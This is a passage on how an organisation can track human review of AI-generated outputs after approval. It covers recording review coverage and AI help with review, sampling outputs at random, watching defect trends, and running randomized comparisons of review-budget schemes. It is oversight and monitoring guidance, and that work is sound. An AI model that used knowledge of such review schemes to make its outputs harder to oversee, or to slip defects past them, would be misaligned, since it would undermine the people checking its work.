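The organisation also needs to know what happened after approval. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording whether a person reviewed each AI-generated output, how much AI helped with the review, and which defects were found later and how severe they were. Checking random subsets of outputs keeps the work manageable. If defects increase while the level of review stays the same, the outputs may have become harder to oversee.

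As with RADAR's figures, defect rates under different types of review aren't directly comparable, because the ranking determines which artifacts people read. To compare two ways of dividing the budget fairly, the firm can assign similar teams to them at random, give each team the same number of reviews per artifact, and count the bad uses that get through under each.
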